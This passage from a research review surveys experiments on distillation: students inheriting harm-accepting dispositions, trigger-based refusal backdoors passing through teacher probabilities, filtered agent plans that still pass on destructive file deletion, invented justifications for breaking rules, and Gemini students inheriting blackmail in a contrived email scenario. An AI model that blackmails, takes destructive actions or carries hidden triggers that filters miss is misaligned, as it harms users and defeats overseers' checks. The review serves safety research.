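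| Teacher | Accuracy | | 74.2 | 74.0 | 74.5 |
| | Harm avoidance | | 50.6 | 24.9 | 56.3 |

Students of the two altered teachers became about equally good at science, but their harm avoidance differed by 27.7 points in Qwen2.5-7B, 15.2 in Ministral and 23.5 in Granite. Granite's gain was statistically significant on non-science questions but not on science questions. Every answer in the training sets was correct, so the disposition passed to the students despite the kind of selection by correctness discussed earlier.

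Two more training runs per student gave smaller differences, 18.7 and 23.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 18.6 and 16.7 for Granite. Over all three runs, the difference averaged 23.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 19.6 for Granite. The teachers differed by 31.4 points, so Qwen2.5-7B inherited about 74 percent of their difference and Granite about 62 percent.

Training on the original teacher's answers made all three students avoid harm more often. Ministral and Granite also did so when they learned from the harm-accepting teacher, so a developer who tested only those two students before and after training might have concluded that distillation had made them safer. The harm-accepting teacher's influence shows up only when we compare its students with the original teacher's students.

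Students of the harm-avoiding teacher also became less pragmatic. Qwen2.5-7B's pragmatism fell from 93.5 to 85.4 percent, so some of what it inherited was a general reluctance to accept losses.

Tang and Yen describe a delivery company that can halve its delivery times at a 5 percent risk of minor injuries to pedestrians. Both Granite students listed much the same benefits and risks, but they reached different decisions. The student of the harm-accepting teacher chose the faster routes, partly because leading companies already took similar risks, while the student of the harm-avoiding teacher prioritized the duty to minimize harm.

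### A second teacher family and other kinds of safety

Imprinting was weaker when Tang and Yen repeated the experiment with teachers made from Mistral-Small-3.2-24B. These teachers avoided harm in 21.2 and 48.0 percent of scenarios, a difference of 26.8 points. The difference between their students was 13.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B, 6.0 for Ministral and 0.3 for Granite. Ministral comes from the same company as these teachers but inherited less than Qwen2.5-7B, so inheritance doesn't seem to depend on a shared developer. Tang and Yen did not isolate the cause.

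They also tested whether students complied with openly harmful requests, using two collections, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. The choice of teacher had no consistent effect, but the teachers themselves hardly differed on these tests. On HarmBench, for example, the harm-accepting Qwen teacher complied with 5.5 percent of requests and the harm-avoiding one with 5.0 percent. The students had almost no difference to inherit, so this result doesn't show that refusals are harder to pass on than choices about risk.

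Another test offered the students a tool with harmful consequences when the safe tool kept failing. If the harmful tool had an openly harmful name, the harm-accepting teacher's students chose it more often. For Qwen2.5-7B the rates were 31 percent against 26 percent, and for Granite they were 75 percent against 68 percent. These rates count only scenarios where a student used a tool. Granite's result also depends on counting unfinished scenarios as safe.

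### Whether any student overtook its teacher

No student surpassed its teacher in knowledge. The best student of a Qwen teacher scored 64.2 percent on MMLU-Pro science questions, about ten points below its teacher's overall score. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, the best student scored 45 percent and the Qwen teachers at least 55. Granite followed instructions better than the Mistral teachers, scoring 77 to 78 percent against their 72 to 75. But it was already ahead of them before distillation, at 83 percent, and its score fell during training.

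In the main run, Qwen2.5-7B scored 58.7 percent on harm avoidance, above the harm-avoiding Qwen teacher's 56.3 percent. Its average over three runs was 55.5 percent, so it probably only matched the teacher. After training, Ministral accepted harm more often than the harm-accepting Qwen teacher, but less often than it had before training.

Distillation can apparently shift a student's disposition in ways that have little to do with the teacher's. When Qwen2.5-7B learned from the original Mistral-Small, its harm avoidance fell from 35.3 to 26.6 percent, even though the teacher's rate was 36.8 percent.

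Imprinting is therefore evidence that students inherit dispositions while becoming more capable, but not that they do so while surpassing their teachers.

### What carries the disposition

Tang and Yen looked for the signal in divergence tokens, which made up about 2 percent of the two teachers' answers and were mostly ordinary words, punctuation or formatting. They excluded these tokens from the loss and, as a control, excluded the same number of randomly chosen tokens. The table shows the difference in harm avoidance, in percentage points, between students of the two altered Qwen teachers.

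| Student | Nothing excluded | Random tokens excluded | Divergence tokens excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.7 | 27.1 | 19.6 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 23.5 | 26.1 | 9.5 |

Relative to the random control, excluding divergence tokens removed 64 percent of the difference in Granite and 28 percent in Qwen2.5-7B, without a significant loss of accuracy. The evidence is much better for Granite, because its remaining difference of 9.5 points is well below all three of its ordinary runs, while Qwen2.5-7B's remaining 19.6 points is above its lowest ordinary run, at 18.7. Even in Granite, a substantial part of the disposition must have passed through the other 98 percent of tokens.

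The teachers diverged most often on words that were not about safety, including "spread", "how" and "round" for the harm-accepting teacher and "hold", "outcome" and "alone" for the harm-avoiding one. All six appear in the respective teachers' training sentences, such as one about rounding a risk down. The teachers seem to have carried some vocabulary from those sentences into their science answers. A disposition that a model acquired less artificially might leave different or weaker traces.

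Rewriting the answers did not remove the disposition. Tang and Yen had each of the three student models paraphrase all the teachers' answers before any distillation, then trained every student on every set of paraphrases. In all nine combinations, the student of the harm-avoiding teacher avoided harm more often than the student of the harm-accepting teacher. The paraphrases were not very thorough, though. After Qwen2.5-7B rewrote the answers, more than 90 percent of the words at divergence positions were still present, and about two thirds of the words at those positions were still divergence tokens.

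The model that rewrote the original teacher's answers also influenced the student. Qwen2.5-7B's harm avoidance fell by 14.5 points after training on Ministral's rewrites and rose by 18.6 points after training on Granite's. We can't predict these changes from the rewriters' own dispositions, because Granite avoided harm less often than Qwen2.5-7B did before training.

Tang and Yen also tried on-policy distillation with the Qwen teachers. They compared Granite's and Qwen's probabilities over short stretches of text that both models could score, because the two split text into tokens differently. The table shows harm avoidance, averaged over three runs.

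| Student | Before training | Original teacher | Harm-accepting teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.9 | 35.5 | 28.4 | 35.8 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1 | 39.5 | 33.4 | 42.5 |

The disposition passed through the scores alone, but the differences of 7.4 and 9.1 points are less than half those from teacher-written text. For Qwen2.5-7B, nearly all the effect came from the harm-accepting teacher. On-policy distillation should favour behaviours that the student already shows, and both students already accepted harm in most scenarios. The comparison between the two methods is rough because the amount of training and the learning rate differed. Granite acquired the disposition even though it became worse at the held-out science questions in every on-policy run.

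### Preference training afterwards

Developers often give a model safety training after distillation, which might make its teacher's disposition irrelevant. Tang and Yen tested this possibility on students of the original and harm-accepting Qwen teachers. They trained the students on 5,000 pairs of safer and less safe answers using direct preference optimization, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers.

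Harm avoidance rose in all four students. The difference between students of the two teachers shrank from 14.6 to 12.8 points in Qwen2.5-7B and from 16.6 to 7.0 in Granite. Granite's harm-accepting student ended up at 65.5 percent, far above the 44.7 percent that the original teacher's student scored before preference training. Preference training can therefore more than offset an inherited disposition while leaving a trace of it. The same Granite student's pragmatism fell from 93 to 75 percent.

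Preference pairs written specifically about risks to people closed the gap no better, leaving differences of 15.0 and 7.6 points. Training on the safer answers without the less safe ones for comparison reduced harm avoidance to below 8 percent in all four students, and they complied with at least 60 percent of the requests in HarmBench.

Diluting the training data was more effective for Qwen2.5-7B. When half of the answers came from the original teacher and half from the harm-accepting one, its harm avoidance no longer differed significantly from that of a student trained only on the original teacher. Granite needed three quarters of its answers from the original teacher for the same result.

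### Benchmark knowledge and triggered refusals

Harm avoidance can influence choices in many situations, while other traits appear only in response to a particular signal. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) compared one trait of each kind. Some teachers had trained on benchmark questions, and others had a backdoor that made them refuse any request containing a certain trigger but otherwise behave normally. Teacher and student always came from the same family, either Qwen or Gemma, so the study covers what different channels carry rather than transfer between families.

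The four training methods used either number lists or answers to general questions, and trained students on either sampled text or the teacher's probabilities for its 1,000 most likely tokens. The table shows scores averaged over four students. The refusal figures are for the trigger that transferred best, which was made of common words.

| Test | Before | Numbers, sampled | Numbers, probabilities | General answers, sampled | General answers, probabilities |
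|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 26.3 | 29.4 | 28.2 | 31.1 | 31.1 |
| ARC-Challenge | 72.7 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 75.9 | 75.2 |
| Refusal when triggered | 0.8 | 1.1 | 5.0 | 1.1 | 57.5 |

Average scores on both benchmarks rose through every channel, even lists of numbers. The GPQA gains are very small. Three points on GPQA Diamond is about six questions, and before training most of the students scored close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. Mansurov and colleagues tested one small student with a control teacher that had not trained on the benchmark. When both teachers wrote numbers, the student of the benchmark-trained teacher answered only three more GPQA questions correctly than the student of the control teacher.

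The evidence from ARC-Challenge, a larger set of school science questions, is stronger. The same small student scored 56.3 percent after training on numbers from the benchmark-trained teacher and 47.4 percent after training on numbers from the control, a difference of about 100 questions. The teacher had not trained on the test questions, so the student must have learned something more general than answers, perhaps only a better way of handling multiple-choice questions. But most conditions had a single training run, and the Gemma students showed no clear gain on this test.

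No student came near its teacher on GPQA. On ARC-Challenge, all four versions of the larger Gemma student beat their teacher, by up to 1.6 points. But their lead again came from the model they started from, which already beat the teacher because extra training had made the teacher slightly worse.

The backdoor behaved differently. The teachers refused at least 98.5 percent of triggered requests, while students trained on sampled text refused 1.7 percent on average across all the triggers, no more than before training. When trained instead on the teacher's probabilities for general answers, the larger Gemma student refused 85.5 percent of requests containing the common-word trigger, the smaller one 56.5 percent, and the two Qwen students 69 and 19 percent. None of them had seen a triggered example. They refused in their own words instead of repeating the teacher's fixed sentence, so a search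 for that sentence would have found nothing.

Probabilities pass on a behaviour that sampled text does not because they record even a small rise in the teacher's chance of refusing. Suppose part of the trigger appears in 3,000 ordinary requests and raises the teacher's probability of starting a refusal to 1 in 1,000 for each. Only about three of the sampled answers will be refusals, but a student that learns from probabilities receives the slightly raised probability at the start of all 3,000 answers. This also explains why a trigger built from common words worked best, since parts of it turn up in ordinary training data, whereas a rare string almost never does.

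### Agents trained on cleaned records

Developers often train small language-model agents, which use tools to carry out tasks, on records of a larger agent's actions. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a coding agent trained on records of its actions and found that the student used all of the teacher's kinds of action but varied them less. The study had no comparison student, so we can't tell how much of the resemblance was inherited and how much came from both agents working with the same tools.

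Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, tested whether students would acquire a destructive tendency that had been filtered out of their training data. They trained a Llama-3.1-8B teacher to delete files and accounts, then had it write plans for safe tasks such as producing a report. They discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word such as "delete" or "purge". Students trained on the remaining plans were then given 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, in which they could choose a destructive or a reversible action.

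A student with the same base model chose a destructive action first in 35.5 percent of trials, compared with 1.2 percent for the untrained model. Some of this was a side effect of distillation. The teacher wrote very short plans that committed to one action immediately. A control teacher wrote in the same format but preferred reversible actions, and its student still chose a destructive action first in 6.9 percent of trials.

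The control's student behaved more like the untrained model when agents could investigate before acting. In a simulated environment where actions took effect, the biased teacher's student irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9 percent of its attempts, compared with 11.2 percent for the control's student and 6.4 percent for the untrained model. The biased teacher's student mostly obeyed explicit instructions not to destroy anything.

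These averages combine training runs with very different results. In the test of first choices, three runs of the same experiment gave 59.8, 8.8 and 37.8 percent. The evidence for transfer between families is even weaker. A Qwen student of the Llama teacher averaged 25.5 percent, up from 16.2 before training, but one of its three runs scored 3.6 percent, and this pair had no control teacher.

They did not find what carried the tendency. The visible actions in the filtered plans were, if anything, more cautious than the control teacher's. The filter itself may have played a role, since it removed between 39 and 84 percent of the biased teacher's plans and almost none of the control's. Which plans remained could carry information, much as Long and Paulo gave a model a preference by choosing which random numbers to leave out. However, larger models passed on the tendency even though the filter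 kept most of their plans.

The student's general ability hardly changed. It scored slightly lower than the untrained model on one standard test, the same on another and slightly higher on a third. The experiment is therefore evidence about what a student inherits, but not about what happens when it surpasses its teacher.

### Motivated reasoning and a case without inheritance

A student may also inherit a way of justifying its choices. Koghuashvili (2026), in *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation*, studied a version of Qwen3.5-9B that was trained to favour gambles and sometimes invented reasons why it could break a rule against them. The original Qwen model, a Gemma model and a Llama-based model did the same after being trained on its reasoning and answers. Other Qwen students learned from the unaltered model for comparison.

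The habit could pass to the student even when the training data contained only dilemmas in which both options were allowed. A filter for rule-breaking answers would have removed nothing. The preference for gambles was still visible in the data, so it was less hidden than a disposition passed on through science questions.

*What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* (Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla, 2026), a study by the AI company CTGT, found no such transfer in American models trained on financial reasoning written by DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model. The teacher scored 45 points higher on a measure of censorship for questions sensitive in China than for matched questions on other subjects. The students became better at financial reasoning but were no more censored than before. A student that learned from its own outputs did just as well on finance as one taught by a more advanced Chinese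 model, so the students may have needed little from the teacher to improve.

### Which traits travelled by which channel

| Trait | Text sampled from the teacher | Teacher's probabilities or scores |
|---|---|---|
| Harm avoidance | Passed between families, though much more strongly from one teacher family than the other | Passed between families, less strongly |
| Benchmark knowledge | Passed within a family, with small gains | Passed within a family, with small gains |
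| Destructive actions by default | Passed within a family, with weak evidence between families | Not tested |
| Motivated reasoning | Passed between families | Not tested |
| Refusal after a trigger | Did not pass | Passed within a family, in up to 85.5% of cases |
| Destructive actions after a trigger | Did not pass | Not tested |
| Political censorship | Did not pass between families | Not tested |

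The traits that passed through sampled text affect a model's behaviour in many situations, whereas those that did not pass depended on something absent from the training data. The destructive actions in the second-to-last row come from another experiment by Dang and colleagues, in which the teacher preferred them only after a certain phrase. That teacher had learned its habit less firmly than the others, so the result is not a clean test.

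It can be hard to tell in advance whether a trait is broad. One teacher's willingness to accept harm changed how it worded even its answers about science. This may be partly because of how the researchers trained the teachers. They trained the backdoored models to behave normally without the trigger, which keeps traces of the backdoor out of ordinary answers, but they didn't train the harm-accepting teacher to keep its ordinary answers unchanged. Most dispositions that a model picks up by accident would also lack this constraint, so they may behave more like the willingness to accept harm than like a backdoor.

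A different base model offers some protection, but Dong and colleagues warn against relying on it, since the traits they passed from Qwen to Gemma became stronger with more data. The protection may also be weaker when a student learns from the teacher's full probabilities, the kind of signal that passed on the triggered refusals. None of these experiments tested this with a student from another family.

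## Inherited traits in Gemini and in openly released models

In most of the experiments in the last two sections, researchers deliberately gave a teacher a trait and then looked for it in the student. Commercial models also have habits that nobody chose, and developers who train a new model on another model's answers may pass these on without noticing. In June 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a study that tried to trace three such traits in its Gemini models. The study does not address whether students surpass their teachers.

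After pre-training, Gemini goes through supervised fine-tuning, where it learns to reproduce written answers to many prompts, and then through further stages such as reinforcement learning. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* compared the finished Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions whose training stopped after supervised fine-tuning. The finished and fine-tuned versions behaved similarly on tests of misalignment, refusals and cheating at programming tasks, so the fine-tuning answers are a natural place to look for the source of a trait. When a teacher model writes those answers, supervised fine-tuning is a form of sequence distillation.

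### Three unwanted traits

The team measured each trait with a separate test, and another model graded the responses:

- Date confusion is the share of responses in which the model doubts that it is really 2026. The test has 800 prompts that ask for summaries of documents dated 2026.
- Blackmail is the share of runs in which the model blackmails someone in a contrived scenario. The model handles a fictional company's email and comes across evidence of an affair, which it could use as leverage.
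- Negative emotion is the average intensity, from 0 to 10, of the distress that the model expresses when a user keeps telling it that it is wrong.

In the third test, from *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave nine models unsolvable number puzzles and other questions and rejected every answer. In eight-turn conversations, more than 70 percent of Gemma 3 27B runs scored 5 or higher, compared with less than 1 percent for every model outside the Gemma and Gemini families. A typical response at that level includes the line "Why is my brain struggling?"

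Soligo and colleagues also had pretrained and finished versions of Gemma, Qwen and Olmo continue the same half-written responses. The pretrained models expressed similar amounts of distress. Later training increased it in Gemma and reduced it in Qwen and Olmo, so the trait seems to arise mostly after pretraining.

### Same prompts, different authors

To find out whether the answers cause a trait, Google DeepMind kept the prompts fixed and changed which model had answered them:

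1. The team took 10,000 random prompts from the fine-tuning data of Olmo 3, an open model that shows none of the three traits.
2. It collected four sets of answers to these prompts. One was Olmo's original set, written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, wrote the others.
3. It trained the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on each set, which gave four students.
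4. It tested the students for the three traits, and also tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi and GLM.

The students had the same starting weights and prompts, so any consistent difference between them must come from the answers. If all four had doubted the date, the cause would have to be pre-training or the prompts.

Date confusion and blackmail persisted in the student of Gemini 3.1 Pro but not in the student trained on Olmo's answers. The students of Kimi and GLM also scored roughly in line with their teachers, so the resemblance between student and teacher doesn't depend on something peculiar to Olmo's answers.

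Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the team switched from Gemini's own fine-tuning data to the Olmo prompts, whichever model had written the answers. Gemini 3 Flash also expressed more distress than Olmo after both had trained on Olmo's data, which suggests that pre-training contributes too.

Inherited traits also differed in strength between students and teachers. Students doubted the date less than their teachers did but blackmailed more often. Google DeepMind takes this as evidence that students don't simply copy their teachers' traits.

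Olmo itself did not blackmail anyone, but this is weak evidence about its values, because its reasoning almost never showed that it had noticed the opportunity. The Gemini student trained on Olmo's answers noticed the opportunity only slightly less often than the other students, and it was the least likely to blackmail after noticing. Ability alone therefore doesn't explain the difference in blackmail rates between the students.

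Swapping the answers is an intervention, so it is much better evidence about cause than finding that two released models share a habit. But Gemini 3.1 Pro differs from the other teachers in style, knowledge and many habits, so the experiment shows only that something in Gemini's answers makes the student doubt the date. It doesn't show that Gemini's own doubts about the date are responsible. Tang and Yen could draw a stronger conclusion because they made their teachers from one model and trained them to differ in a single disposition.

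### Dropping answers and replacing them

The team then mixed Gemini's answers with Olmo's to find which answers caused these behaviors. When it randomly chose which prompts each model answered, date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share. The blackmail results were noisier, and it took fewer Gemini answers to produce the behavior.

Next, the team picked out prompts that seemed likely to matter. For date confusion, these were the 734 prompts where either model's answer mentioned a date. For blackmail, they were the 540 where either model's answer involved role-play. The same pattern appeared for both traits:

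| Suspect prompts | All other prompts | Trait in the student |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's answers | Olmo's answers | Present |
| Olmo's answers | Gemini's answers | Absent |
| Dropped | Gemini's answers | Present |
| Dropped | Olmo's answers | Absent |

Changing the author of 5 to 7 percent of the answers was enough to create or remove a trait, but deleting the same prompts had almost no effect. Filtering negative emotion out of Gemini's own fine-tuning data had failed in a similar way.

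A student that never sees a question about dates has to infer how to answer one from the remaining answers, most of which come from the teacher with the trait. A student trained on replacement answers sees examples of an assistant treating a 2026 document as normal. Correct spellings suppressed the planted error "tha" in the same way.

Google DeepMind thinks that Gemini blackmails because it tends to role-play, and that a student that learns to role-play also learns to blackmail. But role-play can't be the whole explanation, because almost every other group of answers the team swapped also affected blackmail. Blackmail increased even when the team used Gemini's answers for only 89 prompts, less than 1 percent of the data, and Olmo's answers for the rest. Those 89 prompts came from a safety dataset, and Gemini or Olmo had refused each of them. None of the other groups affected date confusion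 more than would be expected from their size.

### What could carry the traits

The team considered seven explanations for why filtering works so badly. The table shows how its results bear on each.

| Explanation | How the student gets the trait | Standing after the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Simple generalisation | Mild examples slip past the filter, and the student extends them | Open |
| Subliminal learning | The teacher's answers carry a signal unrelated to their meaning | Unlikely |
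| Persona from pre-training | The student learns that it is Gemini and adopts what it has read about Gemini | Open, but not as the single cause of all three traits |
| Persona from fine-tuning | The student infers from the answers what kind of assistant it is | Open |
| Gaps in the prompts | No prompt covers the situation, so the student falls back on pre-training | Possible for negative emotion only |
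| Bad prompts | Some prompts cause the trait whatever the answers are | Unlikely for date confusion and blackmail |
| Fixed in pre-training | Any set of answers would produce the trait | Ruled out for date confusion and blackmail |

The team doubts that subliminal learning explains the inherited traits, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash have different starting weights. This is a strong argument against the mechanism in the theorem but a weaker one against hidden transfer in general. Dong and colleagues passed traits from Qwen to Gemma, which are different model families. Two Gemini models may also be similar enough to count as "behaviourally matched", the looser condition in the *Nature* paper.

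The replacement experiment is a better reason to doubt that the signal has nothing to do with meaning. Replacing the 7 percent of answers that involve dates removed the trait. If the signal were unrelated to meaning, this should have reduced the trait only slightly, as replacing a random 7 percent should.

The persona explanation treats fine-tuning as inference. Pre-training teaches a model to imitate many kinds of writers, and fine-tuning narrows these down to an assistant that would plausibly have written all of the answers. Suppose there are only two candidates, persona A, which doubts the date, and persona B, which doesn't. Bayes' rule gives

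log [P(A | data) / P(B | data)] = log [P(A) / P(B)] + Σ log [P(answer | A) / P(answer | B)]

Every answer that is slightly more typical of A adds a little to the sum, even if it has nothing to do with dates. As an illustration with invented numbers, let 700 prompts involve dates and 9,300 not, and let both personas be equally likely at first. Each Gemini answer adds 0.2 if it involves a date and 0.01 if it doesn't, and each Olmo answer subtracts the same amount. The four conditions in the earlier table then give:

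| Date prompts | Other prompts | Sum | More likely persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini: +140 | Olmo: −93 | +47 | Doubts the date |
| Olmo: −140 | Gemini: +93 | −47 | Accepts the date |
| Dropped: 0 | Gemini: +93 | +93 | Doubts the date |
| Dropped: 0 | Olmo: −93 | −93 | Accepts the date |

This reproduces all four results, including the failure of deletion. But it isn't evidence for personas in particular, because any account in which many small influences add up would reproduce them too. Those influences could be mild examples of a trait, for instance.

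Taken literally, the calculation also wrongly predicts that date confusion should switch on abruptly. With a random mixture, the sum is zero when half of the answers come from Gemini, and at 51 percent it already favours the doubting persona by more than 100 to 1. Date confusion instead rose smoothly, which would require the student to blend personas rather than choose one. Google DeepMind regards the smooth rise as mild evidence for a persona, since no small set of answers was decisive. It regards the differences between the three traits as evidence against a single underlying "Gemini-ness".

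Fine-tuning can change which model a student identifies itself as. *Model self-identification could be subliminally transferred* reports that OLMo-3-32B identified itself as GPT in 70.5 percent of tests after training on answers by GPT-4o, compared with 45.5 percent after training on answers by people. Pythia was the only pretrained model in the comparison that did not show a significant increase. Models with more recent training data also identified themselves more often as Claude or Gemini after training on those models' answers. A plausible reason is that recent web text contains more writing by and about these assistants, so a student may link the answers to its teacher and draw the rest of the persona from its pretraining data.

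An Olmo model fine-tuned only on coding problems still picked up several habits of a general assistant. It had already shown many of these habits to some degree before fine-tuning, which fits the idea that training brings out an existing persona.

### The same traits in open models

An open replication of the Gemini study used about 20,000 prompts from the Olmo collection, with a teacher and student from different model families. It used LoRA instead of full fine-tuning and, like the Gemini study, measured only inheritance.

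To test whether a student inherits negative emotion, the pretrained version of Qwen3.5-9B was trained on answers from Gemma 3 27B. A filter removed every answer with even a trace of negative emotion, about 5 percent of the total. The student still expressed more distress than a student of Llama 3.1 70B. The effect was small, with an average distress score of 0.68 out of 10 and few responses above 4. A stricter filter that removed twice as many answers lowered the average only to 0.63.

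The replication also tested whether the student was distressed because it identified as Gemma. Removing all answers that mentioned Google, Gemma or related names changed what the student called itself but left its distress unchanged. The distress therefore doesn't require a named identity, although the student could still have adopted a persona without a name.

This result seems to conflict with Google DeepMind's finding that negative emotion hardly depended on the teacher. But Gemma 3 is an unusually emotional teacher, and an effect of less than one point would be easy to miss in a student that starts at Gemini's higher level of negative emotion.

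For blackmail, the teacher was Gemma 4 31B, which blackmailed in nearly every run. The results depended heavily on the student:

| Student | Blackmail before training | Blackmail after training |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 4.7% | 26% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, pretrained only | Not given | 0–1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, pretrained only | 0% | About 3% |

The Nemotron result held across three training runs, with rates between 21 and 31 percent. Llama's low rate is weak evidence about its dispositions, because the model was too small to handle the scenario and nearly half of its responses ended in gibberish. Qwen did engage with the scenario, and in one run it set the emails about the affair aside as personal. Unlike the other two, Nemotron had already been trained as an assistant, but it was far larger, so we can't tell which difference mattered.

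Nemotron blackmailed much less often than its teacher, whereas the Gemini students blackmailed more often than theirs. But as with Gemini, replacing answers worked better than dropping prompts. Dropping the 844 prompts related to role-play left blackmail at 26 percent. Replacing the answers to those prompts with ones by Qwen3.5-9B, which blackmails in 2 percent of runs, cut the rate to 8.7 percent but didn't remove the trait completely. The difference between dropping and replacing therefore doesn't depend on Google's private training process.

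### Conflicting results on Chinese censorship

The third trait in the replication was denying facts that are politically sensitive in China. The teacher, Qwen3.5-9B, denied about 44 percent of the documented facts covered by 90 test questions. The student, Llama 3.2 3B, denied about 1 percent before training. A filter for answers on sensitive Chinese subjects removed only four in 20,000. After training on the rest, the student denied about 35 percent of the facts.

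The untrained Llama is a weak baseline, since a small model that learns to answer confidently might deny facts because it doesn't know them. But when the training data also included answers to 660 questions about China from Gemma 3, an honest teacher on this subject, the student denied only about 5 percent of the facts in the separate test, compared with 48 percent when Qwen answered the same questions. Early follow-up work suggests that general political content in the 20,000 answers, which the filter did not target, may explain some of the effect.

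This result conflicts with the CTGT study, where Yu and colleagues found that students of DeepSeek V4 Flash learned financial reasoning but not censorship. They paired each question about China with a similar one about another country, for example matching the Great Leap Forward famine with the Holodomor in Ukraine. Four AI judges scored the answers for censorship from 0 to 100. On 76 pairs about politics, the student GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.4 points higher for China than for the other countries before training and 1.4 points lower afterwards. Its teacher's scores differed by 45 points.

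CTGT has a commercial interest in this result. According to Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, the company sells distilled models, and financial firms have hesitated to use models based on Chinese ones partly because they fear inherited censorship. CTGT's own models aren't distilled from Chinese ones, but it still benefits if customers worry less about what distillation passes on. It has published its test questions and code, so others can check the measurements.

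The training gave the student little opportunity to pick up censorship. CTGT's founder, posting as cgorlla in *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship*, explains that the method finds the point where the student makes a mistake, adds a hint there, and trains on about 100 tokens of corrected reasoning. None of the data concerned sensitive Chinese subjects. One commenter quotes CTGT's article, which lists 220 training prompts and 176 on-policy examples. Several others object that such narrow data could hardly have changed the student's political answers. One defender replies that the data was deliberately unrelated, because the study tests for hidden transfer.

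A third source of evidence is the set of six smaller models that DeepSeek itself distilled from its R1 model. *R1dacted* (2025) tested them on 10,030 questions that R1 had censored, and they censored between 0.15 and 0.30 percent. The three studies differ in almost every respect:

| | Open replication | Yu and colleagues | *R1dacted* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Qwen3.5-9B | DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek-R1 |
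| Student | Llama 3.2 3B, pretrained only | GPT-OSS-120B, already an assistant | Six Qwen and Llama models |
| Training data | About 20,000 answers on many subjects | A few hundred examples about finance | About 800,000 examples |
| Measure | Share of documented facts denied | Extra censorship compared with matched questions | Share of questions with a refusal or stock answer |
| Result | From 1% to 35% | From 0.4 to −1.4 points | 0.15–0.30% |

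The choice of student may matter because a pretrained model has no settled way of answering political questions, so it could adopt its teacher's. GPT-OSS already had one, and a few hundred corrections to financial reasoning were unlikely to change it. The amount of data probably matters too, since Dong and colleagues needed tens of thousands of examples to pass traits between model families. But DeepSeek's own students trained on far more data than the Llama student and showed almost no censorship.

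That last comparison may depend on the measure. *R1dacted* looked for refusals and for a stock answer favourable to China, so a student that discussed a subject at length while denying a well-documented fact could pass its test and fail the one in the replication. Giving all of these students the same questions would show how much of the conflict is real.

A student easily learns censorship when its training data contains it. *R1dacted* added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 reasoning examples and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them. The student then censored 191 of 200 other questions about Taiwan (95.5 percent), yet it scored higher on three mathematics and science tests than it had before training. With only ten censored examples, all using the same refusal, it censored 98.5 percent. DeepSeek's training data therefore probably contained very few censored answers. The replication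 is harder to explain, because its student learned to censor from data with hardly any visible examples of censorship.

### An audit of distilled reasoning models

*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared open reasoning models with ordinary chat models of matching families and sizes, between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters. Some of the reasoning models, including DeepSeek's, were made by distillation. The table gives average percentages, and lower is better in every row.

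| Test | Chat models | Distilled models |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, neutral instructions | 17.7 | 20.3 |
| Toxicity, instructions to avoid it | 13.5 | 13.8 |
| Stereotyping, neutral instructions | 4.9 | 10.5 |
| Stereotyping, general attempts to provoke it | 1.8 | 8.8 |
| Private data leaked, direct request | 86.3 | 81.5 |
| Private data leaked, after examples of refusing | 22.4 | 5.1 |
| Private data leaked, after examples of leaking | 96.5 | 49.7 |
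| Refusal to judge ordinary ethical questions | 0.5 | 32.0 |

Distilled models were about as toxic as the chat models, produced stereotypes more often and protected private data better. The names, addresses and other details they leaked came from the prompt, so these leaks differ from the memorization that Pawelczyk and colleagues measured.

Kini and colleagues suggest that teachers may have passed on or amplified the stereotypes. They compared the students with chat models rather than with their teachers, so the comparison can't establish this. If a teacher rarely produces stereotypes, its student must have acquired the tendency in some other way.

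In the same audit, however, models that learned to reason through reinforcement learning produced even more stereotypes, 14.4 percent under neutral instructions and 11.2 percent under general provocation. They were rewarded for things such as correct answers and format, not for imitating a teacher. Learning to reason at length may therefore increase stereotyping by itself, and a distilled model could show the same increase without copying its teacher's prejudices.

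The improvement in privacy is equally ambiguous, because a student might have inherited its teacher's caution or might simply refuse more often, as it did on ordinary ethical questions. To tell which, we would need the teachers' scores and a second set of students trained on the same prompts with answers from a different teacher, as in the Gemini experiment.

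## Attempts to keep the ability and remove the trait

If developers can remove a trait from a student without making the student less capable, the trait and the ability are separable. Researchers have tried to do this by altering the teacher, the training data or the finished student. Their experiments cover only inheritance, since none was designed to produce a student better than its teacher.

### Distilling a teacher that has unlearned something

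Unlearning means training a model to suppress an ability, such as knowledge of biological weapons. The effect is usually shallow, and a few steps of fine-tuning bring the ability back. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether it lasts longer if the unlearned model then teaches a new one. One of their models, with 100 million parameters, trained on equal amounts of English and Korean and had to lose its Korean. Another had to lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. The main experiment had three steps:

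1. The researchers suppressed the unwanted ability, for example by training the model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens when it reads Korean.
2. They distilled this model into a student with the same architecture and random starting weights, using the teacher's full probabilities.
3. They fine-tuned the student on the unwanted material for up to 500 steps at several learning rates, and recorded the best performance that any of these runs recovered.

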